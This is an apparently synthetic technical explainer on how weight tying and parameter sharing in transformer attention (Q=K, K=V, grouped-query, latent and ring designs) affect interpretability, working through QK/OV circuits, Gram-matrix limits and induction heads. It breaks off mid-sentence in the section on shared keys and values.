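# How weight tying and parameter sharing affect the interpretability of attention

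## Attention heads, their four weight matrices and the ways of sharing them

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Attention is the part of a transformer that carries information between positions in the text, so that a prediction at the end of a paragraph can depend on a name at its beginning. Each layer has many small units, called attention heads, that do this in parallel. In the standard design, multi-head attention (MHA), each head has four learned matrices of its own: query, key, value and output.

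Many newer designs give up some of that independence. Weight tying forces two roles in a model to use the same matrix, for example one matrix for both keys and values. Parameter sharing is the broader term for using one set of weights in several roles, heads or layers. Designers mostly share weights to save memory, but a few hope to make the model easier to understand. This is also the aim of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. Sharing leaves fewer distinct matrices to explain, but the remaining ones may do the same work between them, in which case the explanation is no shorter.

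### The residual stream and one head, step by step

Each position $i$ in the text has a running vector $x_i$, which begins as the embedding of the token there (a learned list of numbers that represents the token). Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. The sequence of these vectors is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Besides attention, each layer normally has a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on every position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns $x_i$ into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the prediction for the next token.

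Take a model whose residual stream has $d = 1024$ numbers per position and whose heads work with $d_h = 64$. A head's matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each turn 1,024 numbers into 64, and $W_O$ turns 64 back into 1,024. The head first computes a query, a key and a value at every position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

It then scores each earlier position $j$ (and position $i$ itself) by how well the key there matches the query at $i$:

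$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When $A_{ij}$ is large, the head "attends" from $i$ to $j$. Finally the head averages the values using these shares, converts the average back to full width and adds it to the stream:

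$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Textbooks usually glue the results of all heads together and multiply once by a single large output matrix. That is the same calculation. Elhage and colleagues split the large matrix into one block per head and show that the heads work independently, each adding its own term. (Real models also rescale the stream before each read, which the formulas here leave out.)

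The term "attention weights" often means the shares $A_{ij}$, which change with every text, and not the learned matrices. *Sharing Attention Weights for Fast Transformer* (2019), for example, describes the matrix of connection strengths between positions as a weight matrix. Here "weights" always means learned parameters, and $A$ is the attention pattern.

### Why researchers study two products and not four matrices

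Substituting the definitions of $q$ and $k$ into the score gives

$$q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The query and key matrices affect the model only through this product, the QK circuit. The head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, so the value and output matrices likewise matter only through their product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the OV circuit. Both products are 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because the head's queries, keys and values each have 64 dimensions.

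This means the four separate matrices are not unique. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ by $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(M^{-1})^\top W_K$ leaves every score unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the product, even though every entry of both matrices may change. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) proves this for a whole layer, with a separate $M$ for each head. The same method works for the value and output matrices. This is called a gauge freedom, a physics term for the ability to change a description without changing the thing described.

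So it makes little sense to ask what the seventh coordinate of a key represents, since an equally good copy of the model has a different seventh coordinate. The gauge freedom also shows that ordinary heads have some redundant parameters even without weight tying. In the example head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have 131,072 parameters in total, and $M$ accounts for 4,096 of them, leaving 126,976 that affect the scores. This redundancy is only 3%, so it cannot explain why designs that drop a quarter or half of the attention weights still work.

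Rotary position encoding (RoPE), a common method, rotates queries and keys by an angle set by their position. The score becomes $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K x_j$, where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The head therefore has one QK product for each distance, and $M$ is permitted only if it leaves these rotations unchanged.

The two products are also useful because they separate two functions of an attention head. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, describe these as where information comes from (QK) and what information moves (OV). Elhage and colleagues justify treating them separately with a thought experiment. If a one-layer model without MLPs is run once to record its attention patterns, then again with those patterns frozen, the logits become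 a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity was in the choice of where to attend.

In such a small model, one can multiply each circuit by the embedding matrices to get a table over pairs of tokens. The QK table shows how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the OV table shows which predictions rise as a result. Elhage and colleagues used the tables to explain an odd class of error. A head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK circuit links "keep" only with "in" or "at", the OV circuit links "keep" only with "mind" or "bay", and no part of the head depends on all three words together. The tables therefore predict behaviour from the weights alone, with no test sentences, which is the sort of result people hope for when they try to understand attention.

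In practice, models keep the four matrices separate because this takes fewer parameters. The full $W_{QK}$ of one example head would have over a million entries, while its two factors have 131,072 in total. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick argues that the usual presentation of attention is shaped more by efficient use of graphics processors than by clarity, and he treats the query-key and value-output split as one of several possible factorisations. Most of the sharing schemes below are other factorisations.

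### The induction head

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the current token is "Harry", the head raises the probability of "Potter". It needs help from a second head in an earlier layer, and the two work like this:

1. At the position of "Potter", the earlier head attends one token back and writes into the stream a record that the preceding token was "Harry". This is a previous-token head.
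2. When "Harry" comes up again, the induction head forms a query from the current token. The key at "Potter" comes from the record of the preceding token, so the two match and the head attends to "Potter".
3. The value at "Potter" comes from the token itself. The OV circuit copies it forward, and the logit for "Potter" rises.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output feeds the second head's keys. They found it by examining the weights of two-layer models without MLPs. They later corrected a bug in their composition diagram. The corrected diagram keeps the link to the previous-token head and adds links from a head that attends to the last several tokens to two of the induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested a two-layer model of the same kind with their own measure, which compares the sets of directions that heads read and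 write. The measure was large only for the pairs joining the two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head.

For larger models, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour. The researchers feed the model a random sequence of tokens and then repeat it. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on knowing which words usually go together. Using evidence from 34 transformers, the researchers also argue that these heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only correlational for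 large ones.

The mechanism carries over to production models in some form. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used a visualisation tool to look for induction heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and found several. Some match loosely. One head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream", because its QK circuit matches the vowel sound and not the word. Only the QK matching is loose, since the OV circuit then copies the line break just as a literal induction head's would.

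Induction is a demanding test for weight sharing because the query, key and value each read something different. At "Potter", the key has to encode the preceding token and the value has to encode the current one. A head that uses one matrix for both has to fit both kinds of content into the same 64 numbers, or another part of the model has to separate them.

### The ways of sharing

Most of these designs are meant to reduce the memory used by the KV cache. A model that generates text token by token stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in this cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. It doesn't store past queries because they are never used again. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

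In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026) trained language models of about 300 million parameters in several of these forms. Their models have 20 layers, and the example here is one layer with $d = 1024$ and 16 heads of 64 numbers each. The figures below follow from the matrix shapes and exclude biases. A KV head is one key matrix with one value matrix, and $g(h)$ is the group containing query head $h$.

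| Scheme | Constraint | Attention weights per layer | Numbers cached per token per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention (MHA) | none | 4.19M | 2,048 |
| Q=K | $W_Q^h = W_K^h$ | 3.15M | 2,048 |
| K=V | $W_K^h = W_V^h$ | 3.15M | 1,024 |
| Q=K=V | $W_Q^h = W_K^h = W_V^h$ | 2.10M | 1,024 |
| One matrix with diagonal scalings | $W_Q = D_Q W_S,\ W_K = D_K W_S,\ W_V = D_V W_S$ | 2.10M | 1,024 |
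| Grouped-query attention (GQA), 4 KV heads | $W_K^h = W_K^{g(h)},\ W_V^h = W_V^{g(h)}$ | 2.62M | 512 |
| Multi-query attention (MQA) | one $W_K$ and one $W_V$ for all 16 heads | 2.23M | 128 |
| Compressed latent vector of 256 numbers | $c_j = W_C x_j,\ k_j^h = U_K^h c_j,\ v_j^h = U_V^h c_j$ | 2.88M | 256 |
| Two neighbouring layers, same matrices | $W^{(\ell+1)} = W^{(\ell)}$ for all four | 2.10M (average) | 2,048 |
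| Two neighbouring layers, same keys and values | $k^{(\ell+1)} = k^{(\ell)},\ v^{(\ell+1)} = v^{(\ell)}$ | 3.15M (average) | 1,024 (average) |
| Input and output embeddings | $W_U = W_E^\top$ | 4.19M | 2,048 |

At two bytes per number, the standard form takes 80 kilobytes per token over the 20 layers. Kayyam and colleagues give the total as 2.62 gigabytes for a single text of 32,000 tokens. GQA with four KV heads cuts this to a quarter, and MQA cuts it to a sixteenth. A model can also combine sharing within heads and sharing between heads. MQA with K=V stores 64 numbers per token per layer, 96.9% fewer than the standard form. Tying queries to keys makes the QK product symmetric but doesn't reduce the storage per token, because the model must still store keys and values separately.

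Savings in attention weights are smaller as a share of the whole model. In the example model, attention holds 84 million of the 306 million parameters and the MLPs hold 168 million, so K=V removes a quarter of the attention weights but only 6.9% of the total. Published percentages also depend on which matrices are counted. Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2024), in *Does Self-Attention Need Separate Weights in Transformers?*, proposed the version with diagonal scalings, in which one matrix $W_S$ replaces the query, key and value matrices, and three lists of $d$ multipliers adapt it to the three roles. They count $d^2 + 3d$ parameters against $3d^2$ and report a saving of two thirds, but the saving is half if the output matrix is included. They tested only BERT, an encoder that reads a whole text at once and has no KV cache. The cache figure in the table assumes a text generator that stores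 $W_S x_j$ once and applies the scalings when it needs them.

Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced, constrains the heads in a different way. It stores one short vector per token, the compressed latent, and expands it into separate keys and values for each head. Kayyam and colleagues point out that keys and values stay functionally independent after the expansion. However, the heads all compute them from the same low-dimensional projection of the residual stream. *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention* (McCormick, 2025) reports that in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 this projection has 512 dimensions, compared with 7,168 in the stream, and that queries have a separate projection with 1,536. The 256 in the table is an arbitrary choice for a smaller model, with the queries left at full width.

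Layers can share either their weight matrices or the keys and values they compute. Two layers with the same matrices can still produce different keys and values, because the residual stream changes between them, so the key-value cache does not shrink. If the second layer instead reuses the first layer's keys and values, the cache for the pair is halved.

Tying the embeddings means using one matrix of word vectors both to read tokens in and to predict them. In the example model, which has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, this saves 51.5 million weights, more than half as many as all the attention layers contain. Tying does not change the attention layers themselves, but it is included in the table because it affects what a person can read from a head. In tied models such as GPT-2, as McCormick notes in his series on merged matrices, one can sometimes compare a head's vectors directly with words,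 though this reveals only the part of the head's work that concerns meaning.

### What "easier to analyse" can mean

People who call a model easier to analyse may mean any of three things, and sharing can improve one while making another worse.

They may mean that it has fewer independent weights to explain. This is the easiest meaning to measure, by counting the weights and subtracting the gauge freedom, but it is also the weakest guide to understanding. Elhage and colleagues could write out everything a one-layer model does, but for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's OV table had about 2.5 billion entries. They wrote that no algorithmic mystery remained, but that there was far too much for anyone to hold in their head. There would still have been too much if the model had half as many weights.

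People who call a model more interpretable may mean that each behaviour depends on fewer components. Researchers can test this by ablation. They remove or replace a head's output, check whether the behaviour suffers, and count how many heads matter. Induction in a small model needs two heads. The count can be too low when heads duplicate each other, because removing one may do no harm if another still performs the same function.

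Or they may mean that a person can describe what each component does. Such a description is useful only if it can be proved wrong, so it should predict the head's behaviour on texts its author has not seen. Luger and colleagues found this hard even for a head that looks clear. One early head in Claude Haiku 3.5, which earlier work had studied for its part in tracking line width, does three unrelated things: it links line breaks to earlier line breaks, later pieces of a long word to the first piece, and the last three digits of a year to the initial "1". They also had to correct their description of the year behaviour, because the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor their breakdown of the scores had revealed. For another head, they could say only that its examples fitted a loose template, which was not precise enough to test.

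Sharing parameters may move complexity instead of removing it. This can be tested by comparing two models trained on the same data, one with sharing and one without, that predict text equally well. Complexity has moved if, in the model with sharing, other parts contribute more to the same behaviours, or if each shared part does several jobs that separate parts did before. Ablation can detect the first. For example, if induction takes two heads in the ordinary model but five heads and an MLP in the tied one, the tied model has fewer weights but uses a larger circuit. A possible example of the second is a shared key-value matrix, which Kayyam and colleagues say serves "both addressing and content functions". If neither has happened, the sharing removed something the model did not need.

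A KV head has several functions if removing it breaks unrelated behaviours. In GQA, four query heads share a KV head by design, but if all four use its keys to find the previous token, it still has one function. Heads in production models can have several functions anyway, as the head that handles years, long words and line breaks shows, so a model with sharing should be compared with a matched model without it rather than with an ideal of one function per component.

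Equal performance is the hardest condition to meet. A tied model that predicts worse may have smaller circuits only because it does less. If its designers recover the performance by adding layers or widening the MLPs, researchers have to explain those additions too, which counts against the simplification.

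## What the algebra implies when queries and keys share a matrix

Setting $W_Q = W_K$ halves the number of query and key weights in a head, but some designers do it for other reasons. The Reformer, described below, needs queries and keys to be the same vectors so that it can sort them into groups. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) treats attention as a kernel, a symmetric measure of similarity, and notes that this symmetry requires equal query and key matrices, which reduces what the transformer can express.

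### Tied scores are dot products within one set of vectors

Write $W$ for the shared matrix and $z_i = W x_i$ for the vector that now serves as both query and key at position $i$. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{z_i^\top z_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

Mathematicians call a table of all pairwise dot products of one set of vectors a Gram matrix. It is symmetric, because $z_i^\top z_j = z_j^\top z_i$. Its diagonal is never negative, because $s_{ii} = \lVert z_i\rVert^2/\sqrt{d_h}$ is a squared length. It is also positive semidefinite, which means that for any numbers $w_1, w_2, \dots$

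$$\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big\lVert \sum_i w_i z_i \Big\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

*Deep Tensor Network* (2023) points out that the off-diagonal entries can still be negative, and that the attention pattern can be asymmetric even when the scores are symmetric, because softmax divides each row by its own total. For example, if two positions have scores of 2 and 1 with themselves and 1 with each other, the attention from the first to the second is 27%, while the attention from the second to the first is 50% (ignoring the causal mask, which hides later tokens).

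*Your Query Is My Key* (Sidharth SS, 2026) describes two limits on a tied head, which it calls "walls". The asymmetry wall is that position $i$ must score $j$ exactly as $j$ scores $i$, although retrieval in a language model usually has a direction. The sign wall is that a token can never give itself a negative score, and some combinations of signs are impossible for the scores between tokens.

Both restrictions are visible in the QK product. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign when its two inputs are swapped. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) describes the symmetric part as capturing mutual similarity of content and the antisymmetric part as capturing directional attention. Tying removes the antisymmetric part, since $W^\top W$ is symmetric. It also removes the symmetric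 part's negative eigenvalues. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proves that the symmetric part of almost any untied head has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, provided the head is at most half as wide as the residual stream. The example head from the previous section would have 64 of each if untied, but up to 64 positive and no negative ones if tied. O'Desky took up the question after Migliarini suggested that negative eigenvalues explain the "self-suppressing" behaviour of a head in GPT-2. The theorem weakens that explanation, because nearly every untied head has negative eigenvalues regardless of its behaviour, but a head without them can't give a token a negative score for attending to itself.

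### Why a token usually prefers itself

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths:

$$z_i^\top z_j \le \lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert.$$

If all the projected vectors have the same length $r$, the right-hand side is $r^2$, which is also the dot product of $z_i$ with itself. So no position can score higher than the token's own, and another position can tie with it only if its vector is identical. If the lengths differ, position $j$ can score higher than position $i$ for the query at $i$, but only if $z_j$ is longer than $z_i$, so the token with the longest vector in a text always has its highest score at its own position.

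Kayyam and colleagues saw this in practice as large diagonal entries. They tried dividing the diagonal entries and gradually changing the softmax temperature, but neither gave a consistent improvement. Temperature is a poor remedy because it multiplies all scores by a common factor, which can flatten or sharpen a ranking but can't reorder it.

RoPE doesn't remove the problem either. It replaces $z_i$ with $\tilde z_i = R_i z_i$, where $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, so the score becomes $\tilde z_i^\top \tilde z_j/\sqrt{d_h}$. These scores still form a scaled Gram matrix, and rotation leaves vector lengths unchanged, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument still applies. RoPE does let the head score "x, then y three tokens later" differently from "y, then x three tokens later", because the QK product at a distance of $\Delta$ tokens is $W^\top R_\Delta W$, which is generally not symmetric.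 But neither score can be higher than the larger of the two tokens' scores for themselves.

### An induction circuit with tied heads

Induction needs a previous-token head and then an induction head, and tying causes trouble for both.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) explains that a previous-token head needs a pattern that depends only on position, which it can get by attending to a direction that is constant across the residual stream. Suppose a tied RoPE head does this. RoPE rotates coordinates in pairs, each pair at its own speed $\theta_p$, so if the constant direction has length $m_p$ in pair $p$, the score at distance $\Delta$ is proportional to

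$$\sum_p m_p^2 \cos(\Delta\,\theta_p).$$

Every term is largest at $\Delta = 0$, so the head attends most to the current token. An untied head avoids this by rotating the key by one extra step, which moves the peak to $\Delta = 1$.

Learned position vectors, which older models add to the stream instead of using RoPE, have a similar limit. Suppose a tied head scores each neighbouring pair of positions 1 and every other pair of different positions 0. For the score matrix to be positive semidefinite, the diagonal must be at least $2\cos(\pi/(n+1))$ for a text of $n$ tokens. When $n = 32$, the head must therefore score a token's own position at least 1.99 times as high as the one before it.

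For the induction head, let the stream at each position hold two one-hot vectors (lists of zeros with a single 1): $c_i$ for the current token and $p_i$ for the previous token, as recorded by the earlier head. An untied head reads $c$ with its query matrix and $p$ with its key matrix, so the score is

$$s_{ij} = c_i^\top p_j.$$

This is 1 where the token before $j$ is the same as the current token, and 0 everywhere else. A tied head can't read only $c$ in one role and only $p$ in the other. If it gives the useful match a weight of 1, its score has to take the form

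$$s_{ij} = c_i^\top p_j + p_i^\top c_j + a\,c_i^\top c_j + b\,p_i^\top p_j .$$

(This treats all tokens alike and leaves out matches between different tokens.) Symmetry forces the second term, which is the same match in reverse. The last two appear because the weights for any one token form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & 1 \\ 1 & b \end{pmatrix},$$

which is positive semidefinite only if $a$ and $b$ are positive and $ab \ge 1$. Making one of the unwanted matches weaker therefore makes the other stronger. The simplest tied head has $a = b = 1$ and just adds the two records, so that $z_i = c_i + p_i$.

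In the text A B … A, the head should attend from the final A to B. The table covers three positions and assumes that the two A's follow different tokens, neither of which is A or B.

| Position | Untied score | Attention | Attention, scores × 5 | Tied score | Attention | Attention, scores × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0 | 21% | 0.7% | 1 | 21% | 0.7% |
| B | 1 | 58% | 98.7% | 1 | 21% | 0.7% |
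| Final A (itself) | 0 | 21% | 0.7% | 2 | 58% | 98.7% |

The percentages are the same in both halves, except that B and the final A are swapped. Training would normally sharpen an induction head by making its scores larger, but here larger scores make the tied head attend almost entirely to its own position. Other values of $a$ and $b$ don't help, because the self-score is $a + b$, which is at least 2 whenever $ab \ge 1$.

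Trained heads do not always contain the extra matches that tying would require. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer models without MLPs to recall the label that went with an item earlier in the input. In one version, the residual stream keeps the original input and each head's output in separate blocks, so every possible match has its own coefficient. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, only 19 coefficients can ever become nonzero, 12 of them in the second layer's QK matrix. After training, only one of the 12 is large, the one that compares the current item with the item the first head retrieved. The coefficients for the extra matches (the reverse match and the two same-block matches) stay small. When the researchers allowed only the three coefficients of the induction circuit to change,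 one for each of the model's three weight matrices, the circuit formed slightly faster.

Olsson and colleagues similarly note that an induction head can compute where to attend almost without using the identity of the attended token, but a tied head always uses it, with weight $a$.

### What the causal mask changes

With a causal mask, a text generator uses only one of the scores $s_{ij}$ and $s_{ji}$ for each pair of different positions, so the symmetry $s_{ij} = s_{ji}$ seems harmless. Kayyam and colleagues use this argument, but their account is not entirely consistent. They say that Q=K fails because it "breaks attention directionality", yet they test their remedy for symmetric attention only on tasks without a causal mask, because they argue that the mask already makes attention asymmetric.

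Within a single text, the argument about the mask is mostly right. Any scores for the earlier positions can be copied across the diagonal to make the matrix symmetric, and the diagonal can then be raised until the matrix is positive semidefinite. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) proves that identical queries and keys can produce any such matrix if its rank is no larger than the head dimension. For a text of up to 64 tokens, the example head's vectors could therefore give any ranking of the earlier positions. But this requires a large diagonal, which the causal mask leaves in place.

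The mask also doesn't remove the symmetry between texts, because the same weights handle both word orders. Suppose a tied head without RoPE computes a score of 3 for the query "she" and the key "Mary" in "Mary said she would come". In "When she came, Mary sat down", it also computes a score of 3 for the query "Mary" and the key "she", as long as the residual stream holds the same content for each word in both texts. A head may need to attend from a pronoun to the name it refers to, but it's less clear that it needs to attend from a name to the last pronoun. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (Mehta, 2025) presents separate query and key matrices as the natural way to add such directional relations to a symmetric measure of which words occur together.

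Based on the algebra, the large self-scores may harm language models more than the loss of direction does. One could check this by retraining Kayyam and colleagues' Q=K model with a mask that stops each token from attending to itself.

### Ways round the constraints

The Reformer includes such a mask. Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya (2020), in *Reformer*, wanted to avoid comparing every query with every key in long texts. Their method, locality-sensitive hashing, puts vectors that point in similar directions into the same bucket and compares only the vectors within it. If queries and keys are different vectors, a bucket can contain many queries and no keys. The Reformer therefore uses one matrix for both and scales each key to unit length:

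$$k_j = \frac{q_j}{\lVert q_j\rVert}.$$

The score is then proportional to the length of the query times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a token scores highest with itself, whatever the lengths of the other vectors. The designers subtract 100,000 from this self-score so that a token attends to itself only when it has nothing else to attend to, as with the first token of a text. In three-layer models, they found that sharing the matrix with this mask did not hurt performance.

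This mask is enough to repair the previous-token head. With learned position vectors, the previous token's score of 1 is now the highest, since the causal mask removes the next token. The mask only partly repairs the induction head. In the text A B X A, the reverse match $p_i^\top c_j$ gives X a score of 1, because X is the current token at its own position and the previous token at the final A. With $a = b = 1$, the first A, B and X all score 1 and get a third of the attention each. Setting $a = 0.25$ and $b = 4$, and multiplying the scores by 5, raises B's share to 49%. B can never get more than half, because X always has the same score. And with $b = 4$, any earlier token that also followed an X scores at least 4 and takes nearly all the attention.

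Kitaev and colleagues trained a tied model to copy, but on a task that avoids this difficulty. Their one-layer model saw a string of 511 random symbols twice and had to predict the second copy. Trained with four rounds of hashing, it reached 99.9% accuracy, or 100% with eight rounds at test time. The answer is always the same number of places back, so pairing each position with one earlier position is enough. A tied head can represent this pairing because it is symmetric. Ordinary induction, by contrast, has to find its target by content, at any distance.

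Vectors of unequal length offer another way out. *Gaussian Kernelized Self-Attention for Long Sequence Data* (2021) splits the tied score into a distance term and terms for the length of each vector:

$$z_i^\top z_j = \tfrac12\lVert z_i\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\lVert z_j\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every $j$ and cancels in the softmax. A tied head therefore attends to vectors close to the current one, with a bonus for long ones. This suits tokens that many later positions should attend to, such as a full stop. It doesn't suit induction, because the vector at B can't depend on whether A comes up again later. The model would have to lengthen every vector, which would give none of them an advantage. Lengths that shrink through the text would favour earlier tokens, but in the example with $a = b = 1$ they would have to more than halve from each position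 to the next for every possible match to beat the self-score.

Designers can also add a positional term directly to the score. Position vectors added to the stream, by contrast, pass through $W$ and end up in the Gram matrix. Kayyam and colleagues use learned weights to combine the scores with a fixed grid of sinusoidal values for each pair of positions. Such a term can lower the diagonal or favour the previous token, but it is the same for every text, so it can't separate useful content matches from unwanted ones. ALiBi, a common positional term, would further favour the token's own position because it subtracts a penalty that grows with distance.

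A more direct repair puts another matrix between the two copies of $W$. Sidharth SS considers a fixed skew-symmetric matrix $J$, meaning one with $J^\top = -J$, and the score $z_i^\top J z_j$. All self-scores are then exactly zero. If $z$ holds $c$ and $p$ in separate coordinates, a suitable $J$ gives

$$s_{ij} = c_i^\top p_j - p_i^\top c_j ,$$

so in A B X A the head scores B at 1, the first A and the final A at 0, and X at −1. That is as good as the untied head, but Sidharth SS calls the repair partial because the head still reads only the directions in $W$. The 64 dimensions have to hold both records, which leaves 32 for each, whereas an untied head has 64 for each. The restriction on symmetry is also reversed rather than removed. Two positions with identical vectors now score 0, so without positional information the head can't find repeats of the same token.

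*Symmetric Dot-Product Attention for Efficient Training of BERT Language Models* (Courtois, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) lets the model learn the matrix in the middle, which allows both symmetric and directional matches. In the paper's BERT models, this recovered the accuracy that plain tying lost. In the example head, the learned matrix adds 4,096 weights to the 65,536 in $W$. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* drops the query matrix instead, which saves as many weights as plain tying without producing a Gram matrix.

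### The cyclic ring

Sidharth SS's own proposal is to share matrices between neighbouring heads instead of within a head. Each head $h$ has one matrix $W_h$ and computes $z_i^h = W_h x_i$. Its query comes from its own matrix and its key from the next head's:

$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{(R_i z_i^h)^\top (R_j z_j^{h+1})}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

and the last head takes its key from the first. With 16 heads, a layer needs 16 query-key matrices instead of 32. The scores no longer form a Gram matrix, so a head can have a direction and a token can score itself negatively. With only two heads, each head's QK product is the other's in reverse.

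The unwanted matches come back in a milder form. If every head has to match a query direction $u$ with a key direction $v$, each matrix must contain both, because it supplies the query for one head and the key for another. The product then contains the wanted match of $u$ with $v$ and three "ghost" terms ($u$ with $u$, $v$ with $v$, and $v$ with $u$). The induction example has the same extra matches, with $u$ as the current token and $v$ as the previous one. Early in training, while the heads are still alike, all four terms are equally large, and the combined ghost terms have a Frobenius norm $\sqrt3/2$, or about 87%, as large as the whole product's. Sidharth SS gives this as one reason the ring learns some retrieval tasks later than ordinary attention.

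In a head with a single matrix, the match of $u$ with itself is a squared length, so it is zero only if the matrix maps $u$ to zero. In the ring, this match is a dot product between vectors from two different heads. Training can make it zero by placing the two vectors in separate coordinates, though this again uses up part of each head's 64 dimensions.

The ring has half as many query and key matrices as ordinary attention because each matrix $W_h$ produces the queries of one head and the keys of another. Ablating $W_h$ therefore changes both heads and can't show which one a behaviour depended on, so an analyst has to consider more than one head at a time.

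### What an analyst gains and loses

Plain tying does make the weights easier to read in some ways. Because $W^\top W$ is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $e_k$, and without RoPE the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{k=1}^{64} \lambda_k\,(e_k^\top x_i)(e_k^\top x_j), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0 .$$

In a tied head, each term of the attention score describes one feature, and two positions match to the extent that they share it. An untied head requires interpreting 64 pairs of query and key directions. Tying also removes most of the gauge freedom, leaving only rotations and reflections. Because these preserve lengths and angles, the distance between two positions in the head's 64-dimensional space is well defined, which it is not in an untied head. With RoPE, the shared-feature reading applies only at offset zero, since the query-key product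 is generally not symmetric at other offsets.

A readable feature may still describe a head's behaviour poorly. In the tied induction head with $a = b = 1$, each eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue combines "the current token is Harry" and "the previous token was Harry" in equal parts. An analyst would correctly report that the head matches positions at or just after the same word, but it would be hard to guess from that description that the head was meant to find "Potter".

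If an unwanted match makes the final "Harry" attend mostly to itself, a copying OV circuit raises the probability of another "Harry". To predict "Potter", the model needs a mask, another head or an MLP to prevent or cancel that output, and any explanation of the induction circuit has to include that mechanism.

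## What the algebra implies when keys and values are shared

Tying keys to values (K=V) restricts a head less than tying queries to keys does, because the query matrix stays free. The scores can still be asymmetric, and a token's score with itself can still be low. But the head has only one 64-number summary of each earlier position, which it must use both to compute attention scores and to supply what it copies.

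### One subspace for matching and copying

Write $W_S$ for the matrix that replaces both $W_K$ and $W_V$, and $u_j = W_S x_j$ for the vector it produces at position $j$. The two circuits become

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_S, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_S .$$

In the example head, $W_S$ keeps only 64 of the 1,024 directions at the attended position, so both circuits read the same 64. An untied head can match on 64 directions and copy from a different 64.

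Stacking the two products gives an exact test of which untied heads a tied head can replace:

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_{QK}\\ W_{OV}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} W_Q^\top\\ W_O\end{pmatrix} W_S .$$

The right-hand side has rank at most 64, and any stack of rank at most 64 factors in this way. A tied head can therefore reproduce any pair of circuits that together read at most 64 linearly independent directions. Either circuit alone can still be any matrix of rank at most 64.

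A head loses nothing by sharing keys and values when matching and copying depend on the same information. For example, the head behind "keep … in mind" attends to "keep" because of which word it is, and makes "mind" more likely for the same reason, so a single representation of the word's identity can serve as both key and value.

A tied head also always picks up the feature it matched on. If $\bar u_i = \sum_j A_{ij} u_j$ is the average it collects, then

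$$q_i^\top \bar u_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, q_i^\top u_j ,$$

and the right-hand side is the head's average score (times $\sqrt{d_h}$), which is large whenever the head has found a good match. $W_O$ must then either write the matched feature into the stream or filter it out. In an untied head, the value need not contain that feature at all.

Tying does make a head's keys and values comparable coordinate by coordinate. An untied head has two separate gauge freedoms, one for queries and keys and one for values and outputs, so comparing the third coordinate of a key with the third coordinate of a value is meaningless. A tied head has only one, so after choosing a basis for $u_j$, an analyst can put the rows of $W_Q$ beside the columns of $W_O$ and see whether the head matches on each direction, copies it, or does both.

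### The induction head again

An induction head matches on the previous token and copies the current one. As before, let $c_j$ and $p_j$ be the one-hot records of the current and previous token at position $j$. Let $E$ be a matrix that turns a token into a code of $r$ numbers. An untied head of width $r$ uses

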